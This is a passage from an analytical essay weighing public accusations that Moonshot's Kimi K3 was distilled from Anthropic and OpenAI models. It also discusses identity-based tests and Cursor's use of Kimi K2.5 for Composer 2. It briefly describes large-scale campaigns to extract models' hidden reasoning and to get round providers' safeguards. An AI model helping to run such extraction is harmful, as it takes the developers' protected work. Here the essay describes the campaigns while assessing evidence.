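The most specific dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Moonshot released a preview on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights for 27 July. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his statement that the government had "information" about the distillation and that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling models on a large scale.

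Kratsios did not publish that information. Anthropic's head of public policy thanked him for speaking out and condemned covert distillation in general, but the reply quoted by SiliconANGLE adds no evidence about K3.

Many critics pointed out that Fable became publicly available on 1 July, only 15 days before K3's preview. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, made the same argument seriously, saying that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

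This is a strong argument against the idea that most of K3's abilities came from Fable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. At the average rate in Anthropic's September report, Moonshot could have collected about 3.75 million exchanges in 15 days, more than the total Anthropic had reported in February. It could then have used Fable's text in a last round of training on a nearly finished model. There is no public evidence that it did, and it is unclear how long such a round would have taken on a model of K3's size. The argument also assumes that Moonshot had no access to Fable before 1 July.

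The dates are less of a problem if the teacher was an older Claude model. Anthropic's September report says that the campaigns it attributes to Chinese companies targeted Opus, a less capable group of Claude models. Moonshot's exchanges began in May or earlier, well before Fable's public release. The report describes only one attempt to distil Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up. If K3 did learn from Claude, the published evidence suggests that its teacher was more likely Opus than Fable. The report doesn't support Kratsios's specific claim about Fable, though he may have had information that Anthropic didn't publish.

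Imitating Opus is also unlikely to be the main reason for K3's abilities. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, and a student that outperforms its teacher has usually learned from something else as well. Kratsios himself suggested another reason for K3's strength when he said that Moonshot had obtained advanced Nvidia chips despite American export controls, which would have let it do more of its own training.

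#### Denials and partial explanations

IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation about K3 "entirely unfounded". The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in a statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the American claims lacked evidence and ignored how close together the Chinese and American releases were. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but gave no examples.

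Some researchers think distillation matters but doubt that it explains most of Chinese models' progress. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that it has become less important as these models approach the best American ones and developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. If training on another model's text were enough, he says, any developer could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs, and this hasn't happened.

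Lambert's argument shows that copying text is not enough to build a model like K3, but it doesn't show that Moonshot copied none. A developer could first train its model on another model's reasoning, then improve it through reinforcement learning. It could also use the other model to grade answers during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, has similarly observed that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get close to the best American models with far less computing power.

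K3's weaknesses don't settle the question either. A joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, found that K3 was significantly worse than other frontier models at cyber tasks. But Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards make its cyber abilities hard to copy, so K3 could be weak in that area even if Fable was its teacher.

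Much of the public argument is about whether distillation is theft. Some critics Shen quotes say it isn't, because a model's outputs have no copyright protection, while American officials describe covert, large-scale distillation as theft of intellectual property. Neither view helps establish what Moonshot trained K3 on.

### OpenAI's accusations

OpenAI was more cautious about K3 at first. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's GPT models. On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to one group, but it linked a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports.

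Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* suggests that Moonshot may have used this reasoning to train K3. The dates make a large contribution unlikely. OpenAI says the campaign began on 1 July at a low volume and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's preview. OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests of one type on those two days, far fewer than the millions of exchanges Anthropic reported. The requests may have been for a later model, or for research into what would work. A more general accusation that Moonshot used GPT models before July would need other evidence.

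OpenAI also said that the operators had not broken its encryption or got into a database. Its accusation therefore concerns training on outputs and does not suggest that Moonshot has a copy of OpenAI's weights, so comparing weights would be the wrong test.

The newest accusation is the hardest to check. In October, the news site The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest models. IBTimes UK identifies these as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The Information cited anonymous people with direct knowledge of the matter, and nobody had published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm what they said. Moonshot, DeepSeek and OpenAI had not publicly confirmed it either.

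The sources also said that Chinese developers had turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had tightened its defences. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards reduced the data these developers collected by 90% to 99%. That makes a switch plausible, but a developer could instead have relied more on its own data.

### When a model calls itself Claude

Suspicion of K3 began before Kratsios spoke. The Insider reports that a screenshot spread online in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. Repeated sampling is better evidence than a screenshot, which someone could fake or pick from hundreds of ordinary answers. But it shows only that K3 repeatedly identifies itself as Claude, which could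 have several causes.

A system prompt may cause a Kimi model to call itself Claude. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026), written months before K3's release, describes an earlier version of Kimi that introduced itself as Claude. It notes that Moonshot's service accepts requests in Anthropic's format, so people can use Kimi in tools designed for Claude. If such a tool's system prompt identifies the model as Claude, the model may repeat this. The article also suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi extensively on Claude's outputs. Without a system prompt, Kimi should stop calling itself Claude if the prompt was the cause, but continue if the training was.

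The answer may also have come from Claude itself. If Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, someone who asked the hosted version of Kimi for its name could have received Claude's correct answer. Anthropic doesn't say whether this affected the K3 preview. Any comparison of style or accuracy that uses a hosted model could likewise end up comparing Claude with itself. Researchers can avoid this by running the downloaded weights on their own computers.

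Even without a system prompt or any forwarding, the model could have learned from its training text that an assistant often introduces itself as Claude. That text could have included conversations with Claude that users posted online, or text by another model that had learned from Claude.

A useful test would therefore run K3's published weights with no system prompt, ask about its identity many times in different words and languages, and do the same with other developers' models trained on web text from the same period. If 60% of models trained on Claude's outputs sometimes called themselves Claude, and 20% of models trained only on web text did, finding this behavior in K3 would triple the odds that it was trained on Claude's outputs. This evidence would be useful, but weaker than records that identify the account holders.

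If K3 never called itself Claude, that would be only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on Claude's output, because a developer can easily delete every sentence containing Claude's name before training and still keep the valuable reasoning and code. Calling itself Claude also wouldn't show that K3 learned from Fable in particular, since all Claude models introduce themselves that way.

Researchers could use Rawat and colleagues' test to look for less obvious traces, with an earlier Kimi model as the reference. But if Anthropic's February accusation is right, that model may already have learned from Claude. The test also depends heavily on access to the teacher's reasoning, and Claude shows users only a summary.

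Anthropic is better placed than outside researchers to investigate, because it could use its query logs to compare K3's scores on questions the suspected accounts asked with K3's scores on similar questions they didn't ask. A clear difference would connect the account records to the finished model, which the public evidence doesn't yet do.

### Composer 2

The dispute over Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Cursor, was about inherited weights. Cursor's release announcement in March 2026 did not mention that the company had started from another developer's model. A user then noticed that an internal model name in the data from Cursor's service referred to Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor's staff confirmed that they had started from Kimi K2.5 and trained it further. Moonshot said that Cursor was authorised to use the model.

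The model name alone would have been weak evidence, since developers can name a model whatever they like and may keep an old name after replacing the model. Cursor's confirmation is much stronger evidence, because the company knew how it had built Composer 2 and had little to gain from falsely crediting a competitor. Nobody had to show that Composer 2 wrote like Kimi, since further training may have changed its behaviour considerably without changing where its weights came from.

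Outsiders cannot check Cursor's account by comparing the two models' weights directly, because Cursor has not released Composer 2's. K3's weights are public, but it allegedly learned from text generated by a private model, whose weights are not available for comparison.

The two disputes may also be connected. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, Composer 2 could have inherited traces of Claude along with Kimi's weights, even if Cursor never trained on Claude's outputs. A test could then correctly detect Claude's influence on Composer 2, and an investigator could mistakenly conclude that Cursor, rather than Moonshot, had distilled Claude.
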